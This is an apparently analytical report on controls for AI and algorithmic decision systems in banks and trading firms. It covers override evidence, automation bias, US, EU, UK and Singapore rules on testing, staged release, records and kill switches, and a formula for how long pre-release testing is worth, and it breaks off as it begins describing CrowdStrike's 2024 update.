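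The survey doesn't support the headline of Crosman's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026), which reported the result in American Banker on 10 June. The answers rank each institution's weaknesses, so they can't establish what share of banks lack either control. A respondent who named kill switches as the weakest area may work at a bank that has one but rarely tests it. Another whose bank has no kill switch may have chosen regulatory reporting because that was even worse. The respondents were also individuals, and some may have worked for the same bank.

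Wolters Kluwer's press release encouraged the misreading. It correctly says that the 72% named what they were "least prepared" for, but then says that the 34.35% reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The company's summary page, *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), uses the more accurate wording "weakest preparedness".

### Do overrides improve decisions?

A person who can override the system may still make its decisions worse. Suppose a lender's model gets 50 of 1,000 loan decisions wrong. If loan officers override 60 decisions and are right about 40 of them, they fix 40 errors and add 20, which leaves 30. If they override 200 and are right about 45, they fix 45 errors but add 155, which leaves 160. If every error costs the same, overrides help only when more than half of them are right.

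The best evidence for discretion comes from *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019). The paper studied 428 suppliers that sold on credit to nearly 500,000 business customers and used an outside company's AI model to recommend how much credit to give each one. In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount, while the rest saw only the recommendation. The gap between actual credit and the recommendation grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it.

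Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more in the portfolios of suppliers with the slider than in those without it. The improvement came almost entirely from private firms without social media accounts, presumably because the model had little information about them. For public companies and for private firms with social media accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without. They did worse on customers that several suppliers were competing for. Their total orders grew much more, however, so some may have knowingly accepted a higher risk of late payment to win sales.

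Costello and colleagues did not compare people with AI alone. Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, and the slider made this easier. Two months is also short, and the main measure counted a payment as a default as soon as it was late. Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Random assignment still makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between lenders that chose their own methods.

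Other lending studies also find that people help most when they know something the model does not. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) finds that small-business loan officers added more profit beyond the AI recommendation when they used more "soft" information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database, such as a firm's explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. *Second Opinions* finds that human reviewers set higher interest rates than the AI system did for borrowers with identical recorded profiles, and that these increases predicted defaults the AI system had not predicted. Some of the increases may also reflect excessive caution, which borrowers would pay for.

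In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu varied whether loan officers could see the main factors behind an AI recommendation. Officers who saw them did not disagree much more often, but they chose better when to disagree, especially when the model's reasons seemed to contradict each other. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Outside finance, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, concludes that workers with an algorithm's support probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The researchers had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, because it never made the decisions by itself.

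*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. *Better together* (W. P. Carey News, 2025) describes a separate microloan experiment in which 10.6% of loans defaulted when people used a large set of data on applicants, compared with 5.2% when AI alone used the same data. Default rates alone are weaker evidence than profits, because a lender can reduce them by refusing more people.

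The car-loan result is a problem for escalation because banks usually send their hardest cases to people. A person may do worse than the model when a case is hard because many recorded facts interact in complicated ways. But if it is hard because an important fact is missing from the records, a person who can phone the customer has an advantage. The bank should therefore escalate a payment when an analyst could find out something new, not just because its score is close to 0.90.

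Human review also does not reliably prevent discrimination. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides by lenders do no better than chance or favour already advantaged groups. A bank that wants fair decisions has to measure the results of its overrides by group, as it does for the model.

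Averages can hide large differences between reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they were better at choosing which additional information to use. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to record who made each override and how it turned out.

### When people defer to a wrong answer

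Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine when it is wrong. Someone may follow bad advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the first kind among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI system's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The researchers divide those 38 by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI system was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among those where the expert was right and the AI system was wrong. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make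 them larger.

People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook what a system fails to flag, which is the greater danger for someone monitoring a bank's alerts.

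How much people defer to an AI system depends partly on the design of the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If an analyst can confirm a hold with one click but has to fill in a form to release it, some customers will wait longer because releasing the hold takes more work. Better AI can also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which recruiters were more likely to leave the work to the AI system when its advice was very good.

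In the bank's case, habit may push analysts towards releasing payments. Only one in 56 of the held payments is fraudulent, so an analyst who reviews 84 in a shift will see one or two frauds. An analyst who released every payment without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether analysts are paying attention.

The bank can test its analysts by adding copies of past frauds to their queue, set up so that they cannot move real money. If analysts catch 45 of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The test cases should include some where the customer insists the payment is genuine, because victims of this kind of fraud often believe it is.

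## What do financial regulators ask for?

Regulators have views on most of the safeguards the bank in the example has chosen for itself, but how binding those views are depends on what the system decides. Brokers in the US must have automatic limits on the orders they send, and firms that trade by algorithm in the EU and UK must also be able to cancel all their orders at once. EU lenders will have binding duties for AI credit scoring from 2 December 2027. US federal regulators offer only guidance on fraud systems like the bank's, and the EU's AI Act exempts such systems from the duties it imposes on credit scoring.

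| Rule | Force | Testing | Staged release | Records | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Not enforceable | Validation, usually before first use | Limits on use if validation is unfinished | Inventory and documentation | Nothing specific |
| US framework for bank examiners (Bulletin 2026-54) | Creates no duties for banks | Depends on what is at stake | Approval at key points | Inventory and documentation | Human approval or monitoring, and a way to suspend the system |
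| US Market Access Rule (15c3-5) | Binding | Yearly review of controls | Nothing specific | Written description of controls | Automatic order limits |
| EU and UK trading standards (RTS 6) | Binding | Separate test environment, stress tests | Limits set before deployment | Record of each material change | Kill function |
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Measures and thresholds set in advance | Nothing specific | Logs for at least six months | People who can override or stop the system |

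### Which systems the rules cover

From April 2011, US banks tested their models under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

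SR 26-2 does not cover all the software a bank might use to screen payments. If the bank in the example were American, a conventional fraud model trained on past payments would count as a model under the guidance. A rule that holds every payment above $5,000 to a new payee would not, because it has no statistical theory behind it. A system that scores payments with a vendor's language model would also fall outside the guidance, because the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank would therefore have detailed official advice about the conventional model it was retiring but almost none about its replacement. The regulators expect banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

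The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI of any kind. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. The framework is still useful to banks because it indicates what examiners are likely to ask.

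Under the framework, a system's risk may depend on what it is allowed to do and how much harm a failure could cause, regardless of how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By this measure, the bank's fraud system becomes riskier when it leaves shadow mode, even though the software has not changed.

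State agencies, rather than the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

US rules for trading are much firmer. The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) has applied since 2011 to brokers that send orders to an exchange for themselves or their customers. A broker must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks wrong. This requirement applies whether a trader, an ordinary program or an AI agent produced the order.

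In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm have followed a set of technical standards called RTS 6 since January 2018. The UK kept these standards when it left the EU. Each side can now amend its own version, so a firm that trades in both places must follow both.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud (text reproduced by SpringLex, 2024). Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that the exception applies when fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The bank's loan system would therefore be high-risk, but its payment system would not. Other laws still apply to systems covered by the exception. For example, EU data protection law can entitle people to human intervention when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

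The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that EU banks welcomed the delay, but that from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

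The amendment also clarifies a grace period for existing systems. A lender that lawfully puts a credit-scoring system into service before the duties begin can keep using it without meeting those duties until the design changes significantly. This spares lenders from rebuilding working systems, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old design when a better one is available.

Singapore's proposed AI guidelines would give banks more reason to comply than US guidance does, but less than EU law. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on the guidelines in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and, unlike SR 26-2, include generative AI and agents. They cover an inventory of AI uses, an assessment of how much each one matters, and controls such as testing, human oversight and monitoring. Breaching MAS guidelines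 is not an offence, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. Departing from SR 26-2 has no consequence in itself.

### Testing before use

SR 26-2 describes in some detail how to test conventional models. Developers may test a model on cases and dates they did not use to build it. The bank then compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example in a backtest. Throughout its life, the model needs what regulators call effective challenge: criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to object and have enough standing to get it changed. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

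The bank could do all of this with the replay test described earlier and still not know how many of the held payments were fraudulent. The guidance recognises that data have limits, but leaves banks to decide what to do when nobody observed the outcome. A random release of some held payments, like Stripe's, addresses this problem better than anything in the guidance.

The AI Act comes closer to requiring a promotion gate. Developers of high-risk systems, including lenders that build their own credit-scoring systems, must test them before use against measures and thresholds set in advance. But the Act gives no numbers. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, and systems that follow them are presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October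 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

RTS 6 is more specific. A trading firm must test its algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, which should prevent accidents like the one in which Knight Capital generated live price quotes from test data. It must also check that each algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems and would not contribute to disorderly trading. Under the original 2017 text, it must run a yearly stress test with twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, that it handled in the previous six months. A firm could pass this stress test with an algorithm that makes bad decisions, such as selling heavily into a falling market, because the test only shows whether the firm's systems can cope with the load.

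The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) is the best recent evidence on how firms follow these standards. The FCA examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Their self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018, but some firms had not addressed certain parts of RTS 6 at all.

To simulate stressed markets, some of the firms invented scenarios, some replayed past periods of turmoil, and some did both. The better firms quickly added each new episode of stress to their test data. The weaker ones ran simulations that were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Some firms also focused their testing on whether an algorithm worked, and left the risk of market abuse mostly to checks after trading. Such tests can pass a fast, reliable algorithm that makes its profits by manipulating prices.

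Firms that used outside algorithms relied on their vendors' simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendors had developed them. This is a particular problem for AI because few banks will build their own language models. A vendor can show that a model performs well in general, but only the bank can replay its own payments through the finished system, with its own threshold and rules.

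The FCA's review is useful but hard to turn into statistics, because it mostly describes how "some" or "many" of the ten firms behaved and began with the firms' own assessments. The review creates no new requirements.

### Release in stages

Of the binding rules compared here, only RTS 6 specifically requires limits on a first release. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must limit the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of trading venues it uses. For example, a firm might let a new algorithm trade the shares of 20 companies on one exchange, with orders of up to £50,000 each and a total position of up to £1 million. These limits are similar to the caps the bank put on its limited live release. Because the firm chooses the figures, it could set them too high and comply with the rule while getting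 little protection.

The FCA found that the ten firms released algorithms slowly and in phases. The better firms sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined the results closely. Many firms gave an established algorithm the same review as a new one before using it in another market.

SR 26-2 comes closest to describing staged release when it discusses urgent use. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the guidance accepts that a bank may sometimes need the model sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the relevant people of them and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Suppose criminals discover that a bank's conventional fraud model doesn't check payments to a new kind of account. A revised model catches the fraud, but validating it will take another three weeks. Under the guidance,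 the bank could let the revised model decide only payments to that kind of account, check hourly what share of them it holds and leave all other payments to the old model.

That flexibility is sensible, but banks could easily interpret "urgent" too broadly. The guidance gives no maximum period for using a model before validation is complete. A bank could set its own limit, so that the revised model stops automatically after, say, 30 days unless it has passed validation.

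According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework refers to approval at meaningful points in a system's life. These could include the move from shadow mode to live decisions, although the bank decides what evidence is enough. The Market Access Rule doesn't explicitly require staged release. But in its first case under the rule, against Knight Capital, the SEC treated inadequate controls on installing new code as a breach, so a broker can't safely assume that a rule about orders doesn't affect software releases.

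The FCA also helps firms with live releases through its AI Live Testing programme, which opened in 2025 for firms that are ready to use an AI system with customers or in markets. FCA staff and an outside technical partner work with each firm on matters such as how to evaluate the system and what to monitor. The first group, announced in December 2025, included Monzo, NatWest and Santander. Taking part is voluntary, and each firm remains responsible for its system. The programme could help a bank judge whether 30 days at 1% is a reasonable trial. Other firms can benefit only as far as the FCA publishes what it learns, including what went wrong.

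### Records

Regulators generally want to know what systems a firm has, who is responsible for them and how they have changed. They usually start with an inventory. The FCA found that most of the trading firms it reviewed had a complete one. The best inventories described what each algorithm was supposed to do, who owned it, who could operate it and which markets it traded in. Some others did not name the people approved to operate each algorithm, which could delay staff who need to find someone to stop it in an emergency.

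RTS 6 requires firms to record what each material change to their trading software was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Deciding what counts as material is difficult. Raising an order limit from £50,000 to £500,000 may leave the code unchanged but makes the possible loss ten times as high. Some firms in the FCA's review had no clear written definition of a material change. Others checked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor, and some required a senior manager to approve every change, whatever its size. With AI systems, firms should treat a new prompt or a new version of a vendor's model as a material change unless a test shows otherwise.

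The AI Act goes further and requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

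Six months is too short to judge a loan, because many defaults appear much later. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would lose the record of how the system reached many of its worst decisions before it learned they were bad. The duty to keep logs also applies only to those under the lender's control, so a lender that uses a vendor's system should require copies of the logs in its contract. Otherwise, it may comply with the Act and still be unable to reconstruct a decision.

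An event log may also contain less than the decision record described earlier. For example, it could show that the system scored an application at 10:14 but not which income figure the system used. US lenders have a separate reason to store such details, because federal law entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. Under SR 26-2, documentation mainly helps banks manage their models, such as by tracking exceptions and recommendations, so a bank could document its model well and still not know why it refused a particular customer.

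### Override and emergency stops

The two trading rules address override by requiring automatic limits. The Market Access Rule generally requires the broker to keep its limits under its own direct and exclusive control. If a customer connects an AI agent to the broker's systems, the agent can send any number of orders, but neither the agent nor the customer should be able to raise the limits.

RTS 6 requires similar checks on orders before they leave the firm. All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate checks, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit. This was one of the review's most reassuring findings, although at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the checks.

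Under RTS 6, a firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. This function does not reverse trades already made, such as Citigroup's mistaken sales. The standards require a firm to monitor trading in real time, and the original text requires alerts within five seconds of the event. Fast alerts are not enough if the staff who receive them do not escalate them, as happened at Citigroup.

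The EU requires that a person be able to intervene in high-risk AI systems, but doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. The overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so what a lender needs depends on the system and how the lender uses it.

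According to the European Commission, the lender itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the lender has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can satisfy the duty to monitor by following their existing governance rules, but as worded, this concession does not extend to the duty to suspend.

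These provisions cover most of what the analyst in the earlier example needed to save the house payment, including information, authority and a working control, but they do not mention time. If a lender gives a trained employee full authority to reverse refusals but assigns 400 of them for review in each seven-hour shift, the employee has about one minute for each. The duty to provide "necessary support" could be read as requiring a lighter workload, but a lender would do better to measure how often reviewers find planted errors, as the bank does with copies of past frauds.

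The OCC's framework distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop. According to Morrison Foerster, the choice may depend on the consequences of a mistake, the system's autonomy, how reversible its actions are and how many cases it handles. Sisodia's matrix leaves out the number of cases. For systems that matter more or act more independently, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, keep the service running and compensate customers.

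### The dispute over flexible guidance

Regulators, banks and their critics disagree about how specific the rules for AI should be. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes SR 26-2 as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. The American Bankers Association welcomed it, saying it makes room for responsible innovation.

Supporters of flexibility argue that detailed rules for AI would soon be out of date. A few years ago, for example, a regulator that wanted repeatable decisions might reasonably have required banks to run language models at temperature zero. Some vendors have since stopped offering that setting, so banks would have had to break the rule or use older models, which might well have been worse at catching fraud. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and expects to revise it regularly as the technology changes.

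*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes regulators for removing the old framework for language models, SR 11-7, without replacing it. It accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for these models and that applying it rigidly was slowing their adoption. But examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents, who challenges the results and which person is accountable for each agent, and the bank has to guess what answers would satisfy them. A bank that guesses wrong may also have little protection from its vendors or insurers, since the article reports that vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees and that insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

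The article is less convincing when it infers that such guidance carries the full weight of a supervisory expectation. It bases this on a conclusion by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. The office reached that conclusion under the Congressional Review Act, which determines what agencies must submit to Congress but does not make guidance binding on banks.

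The OCC's framework answers part of the criticism, because the banks it supervises can now see what examiners may consider. But it largely lists things that a bank "may" or "could" do and does not specify how much is enough, so a bank could find out that its controls fall short only after they fail. For example, a national bank might never test its kill switch, and a faulty agent might then block 20,000 accounts while staff try to stop it. Failing to follow the framework would not be a breach, but an examiner might still decide that the bank's controls were unsafe or unsound.

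In October 2026, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The concern was that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI. Flexible guidance depends more on examiners than a fixed rule does, because someone has to judge whether a bank's chosen controls are good enough. Making guidance flexible while also making criticism harder therefore removes two sources of pressure on banks.

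Europe's experience gives some support to both sides. The AI Act's delay shows what can happen when lawmakers set duties before the technical standards exist. But the main safeguards in RTS 6, which dates from 2017, work as well for an AI trading agent as for an ordinary algorithm, because preset order limits and the ability to cancel orders do not depend on how the software chose them.

This suggests that regulators could require every bank that automates high-stakes decisions to limit a new system's first release, keep records that let it reconstruct each decision, and regularly test its ability to stop the system. They could let each bank choose how to validate the model, since the best methods are still changing. A small bank might reasonably object to the cost, so the requirements should depend on how much harm the system could do. Regulators would also have to check compliance. More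 than seven years after RTS 6 began to apply, the FCA found firms that had overlooked parts of it.

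## How much speed do the safeguards cost, and when is it worth paying?

The safeguards cause two kinds of delay. Tests and release gates postpone the bank's switch to a better system, and checks on individual payments make customers wait.

Automatic checks take too little time per payment to matter. No customer would notice an extra 20 milliseconds, even though it adds up to more than five hours a day across 1,000,000 payments. Human review takes five minutes per payment, plus any time in the queue, but it delays only the 900 or so customers a day whose payments go to analysts.

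A review is worthwhile if the mistakes it corrects would cost more, on average, than the analyst's time and the customer's wait. Suppose the time and the wait together cost £4.30 per payment and, as in the earlier example, a wrong hold costs £20 and a missed fraud £400. Reviewing held payments is then worthwhile if at least 22% of reviews lead to the release of a genuine payment, which should be easy when 98% of the payments the new system holds are genuine. Reviewing a random released payment prevents less than a penny of fraud on average, so it is worthwhile only to measure the system's mistakes.

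### The longest worthwhile delay

Suppose a new system, if sound, would be worth £50,000 a day more to the bank than the old one, but has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that would cost £20 million at full release. The bank can use these figures to calculate how long a test stage can delay the release before the delay costs more than the test saves.

Let *q* be the chance of a serious flaw, *d* the chance that the stage detects it, *L* the loss at full release and *B* the daily benefit of a sound system. On average, the stage saves *q·d·L*. If it lasts *T* days, it costs (1 − *q*)·*B·T*, because the bank goes without the benefits of a sound system for that time. The two are equal when

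T = q·d·L / ((1 − q)·B)

*T* is £1,000,000 / £47,500, or about 21 days, if the stage is certain to detect a flaw, and about 10.5 days if the chance of detection is 50%. The table shows how much *T* depends on the other estimates.

| One change to the example, with certain detection | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---:|
| None | 21 days |
| The chance of a serious flaw is 1% | 4 days |
| A sound system is worth £13,400 a day | 79 days |
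| The flaw would cost £450,000 | 11 hours |
| The old system is failing, so a sound replacement is worth £500,000 a day | 2 days |

The £13,400 comes from the bank's replay, in which the new system caught eight more frauds a day and wrongly held 508 fewer payments. A project team that claims £50,000 should be able to explain where the rest comes from. The £450,000 is roughly what the bank would lose if a new version missed all fraud for two weeks and criminals didn't notice. The loss would reach £20 million only if criminals exploited the gap heavily or the bank had to pay large fines or compensation. The 30-day trial suggested earlier is therefore too long on the original figures but easily justified if the benefit is £13,400 a day.

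The formula gives an upper limit on testing time, and the best length is usually shorter. Suppose each day of testing finds 20% of the flaws that remain. In the original example, an extra day costs £47,500, so it must raise the chance of detection by at least 4.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. The seventh day adds 5.2 points and the eighth adds 4.2, so the bank should stop after seven. By then it has a 79% chance of detecting a flaw. On average, it is about £458,000 better off than if it had released the system untested, whereas testing for the full 21 days would gain it nothing.

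The calculation assumes that a flawed system brings no benefit. If it brought the same daily benefit as a sound one as well as causing the loss, the limit would fall from 21 days to 20. The calculation also assumes that losses scale with exposure. A 1% release then forgoes 99% of the benefit and avoids 99% of the loss, so the limit stays at 21 days if detection is certain. This assumption fails if one faulty server can lose hundreds of millions of dollars, as at Knight Capital. The formula also treats a 5% chance of losing £20 million as equivalent to a certain loss of £1 million. A firm that couldn't survive the larger loss should wait longer.

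If the old system is getting worse, each day of waiting costs more than the last. If the daily benefit of replacing it starts at £50,000 and grows by £5,000 a day, the longest worthwhile delay falls from 21 days to about 13. In an emergency, the bank may be able to limit its losses with a simple rule while it tests the new system. For example, if criminals are stealing £500,000 a day through one type of account, holding payments to those accounts might stop 80% of the thefts. That would reduce the loss to £100,000 a day and give the bank about ten days for testing instead of two.

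### Measuring the cost of waiting

A bank should measure its own delays, because vendors' figures may cover a different kind of work. Kumar GS and Tanniru (2026), in *Beyond LLM Wrappers*, report that deployment time for their company's financial AI fell from roughly six weeks to two as staff reused validation methods and connections to accounting software. This is the vendor's own estimate, from 15 deployments over about 11 months with no comparison group. The customers included manufacturers, traders and software companies, and the figure measures installation time, not how long an independent team at a bank would take to validate a model.

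The bank can measure how quickly its fraud models lose accuracy without retraining by keeping last January's version unchanged and replaying each later month's data through it. If the old version catches 72% of frauds in February but only 60% in December, while a regularly retrained version stays at 72%, the old version is missing 12 more frauds a day by the end of the year, costing the bank £4,800 a day at £400 each. This comparison also needs the random sample of released holds described earlier.

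Trading firms often have to act on signals that lose value quickly. A short-lived signal earns less in total, which makes skipping tests harder to justify. Suppose a signal earns £50,000 a day at first and its earnings halve every 30 days, for a lifetime total of about £2.2 million. With the same 5% chance of a £20 million loss, testing is worth a delay of up to about 29 days, longer than if the signal never faded. If earnings halve every ten days, the total is only about £720,000, less than the £1 million expected loss from releasing the signal untested. The firm would then do better to abandon the signal than to trade on it untested at full size. It could still trade immediately with a position limit small enough to make the possible loss acceptable.

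### The arguments for speed and for delay

The best argument for speed is that the old system also makes mistakes. During a 30-day delay, the bank in the example would miss 240 frauds that the new system would have caught and wrongly hold about 15,000 more payments. Nobody has to approve those mistakes, and a manager who asks for another month of testing is unlikely to be blamed for them but could lose their job over a failed release. The bank may therefore delay longer than its customers would want.

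Criminals change their methods, which makes long tests less useful as well as more expensive. A system that spends six months in shadow mode may pass because it recognises scams that are months old. The bank has to keep adding recent fraud to the tests, and extending a test may eventually make it a worse guide to how the system will perform next month.

Competition can also raise the cost of delay. Suppose a rival lender adopts a model that is better at recognising reliable borrowers and offers them lower rates. The borrowers who still come to the slower lender will be riskier on average, so its results will get worse even though its model hasn't changed. But much of the profit from being first is taken from competitors, so a regulator has less reason than the lender to care about it.

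The main argument for delay is that a bank can release a sound system next month, but it may never recover a fraudulent payment it lets through today. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, argued in 2024 that the risks of weak controls rise steeply as AI moves from providing information to helping people act and then to acting for them. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he wanted banks to have controls and clear accountability before each step. He compared this progression to electronic trading, which developed in the same order.

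The bank's own calculation may also leave out harm to other people. Under New York's limits on damages, described earlier, a bank can owe only $41 in interest for a delay that makes its customer lose a property deal. Citigroup lost $48 million on its mistaken order, but that figure excludes the losses of investors who sold shares while prices were down. If customers and others in the market would lose £40 million on top of the bank's £20 million, the longest worthwhile delay rises from 21 days to 63. The calculation must also count what those people gain from the new system, such as fewer frauds and fewer missed rent payments, or it will favour delay too much.

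### Do speed and stability conflict?

Many software engineers dispute that safety has to reduce speed. DORA, a Google research programme, surveys people who build software. Harvey writes in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* that DORA's research has repeatedly shown that speed and stability are not trade-offs, and that the best teams do well on both.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth". It draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 and sorts their teams into seven groups. Two of these groups, which together include nearly 40% of respondents, deliver changes quickly and have few failures.

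This is good evidence that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that speeding up makes a team more stable. Good automated tests probably help with both. The survey also found that 15% of respondents were in a group that worked slowly but had stable systems and good results. The report is less clear about another group, with 7% of respondents, which it first describes as slow and unstable and then presents as a warning against speed without stability. The previous year's data didn't fully fit the claim that speed and stability go together either. The analyst firm RedMonk (2024) pointed out that the medium-performing group had a lower rate of failed changes than the faster, high-performing group.

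AI seems to have made the conflict worse, at least for now. In the 2025 survey, teams that used more AI delivered software faster but had more failures. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the resulting cost an "instability tax". The rise in instability was the second largest of the ten effects of AI that DORA measured, after the gain in individual effectiveness.

DORA demonstrates its calculator with a hypothetical company that adopts AI and increases its releases from 50 to 56 a year, while its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the annual cost of downtime rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. The extra features bring in almost $1 million, and the developers' saved time is worth another $11 million. On these figures AI is easily worth the extra failures, but DORA chose the figures for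 the example and did not measure them.

The conflict may be temporary. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised to see throughput rise before instability falls. Newer data from CircleCI, a company that sells software for testing code, are mixed. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) covers more than 22 million automated test and build runs from August 2026. Success rates on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams weren't delivering any faster. They were starting more work than they could review and combine. A successful build doesn't show that the software makes good decisions.

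DORA's measures are a poor guide to high-stakes decisions because they don't account for how severe a failure is. The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate intervention, so Knight Capital's release would count as one failure, the same as a release that broke a button on a website. A loan model that approves bad borrowers for a year before anyone notices might not count as a failure. Harvey himself warns against comparing very different systems, such as a mobile app and a mainframe.

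In a correction to its 2025 report, DORA suggests that teams with good internal tools may accept more instability because they can recover quickly and cheaply. That may be reasonable for a music app, but a bank that restores its old fraud system in 18 minutes may still be unable to recover the money lost before then.

Harvey more usefully cautions regulated firms against using compliance as an excuse not to improve. If a release takes 60 days and only 30 produce evidence, the bank may be spending the other 30 waiting for a committee to meet. The bank has no chance of detecting a flaw during those days, so none of them is worthwhile by the delay formula.

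### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

The US security company CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). They went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. To respond quickly to new threats, CrowdStrike also sent out smaller files, called Rapid Response Content, that told the software which patterns of behaviour to look for. It did not release these files in stages.

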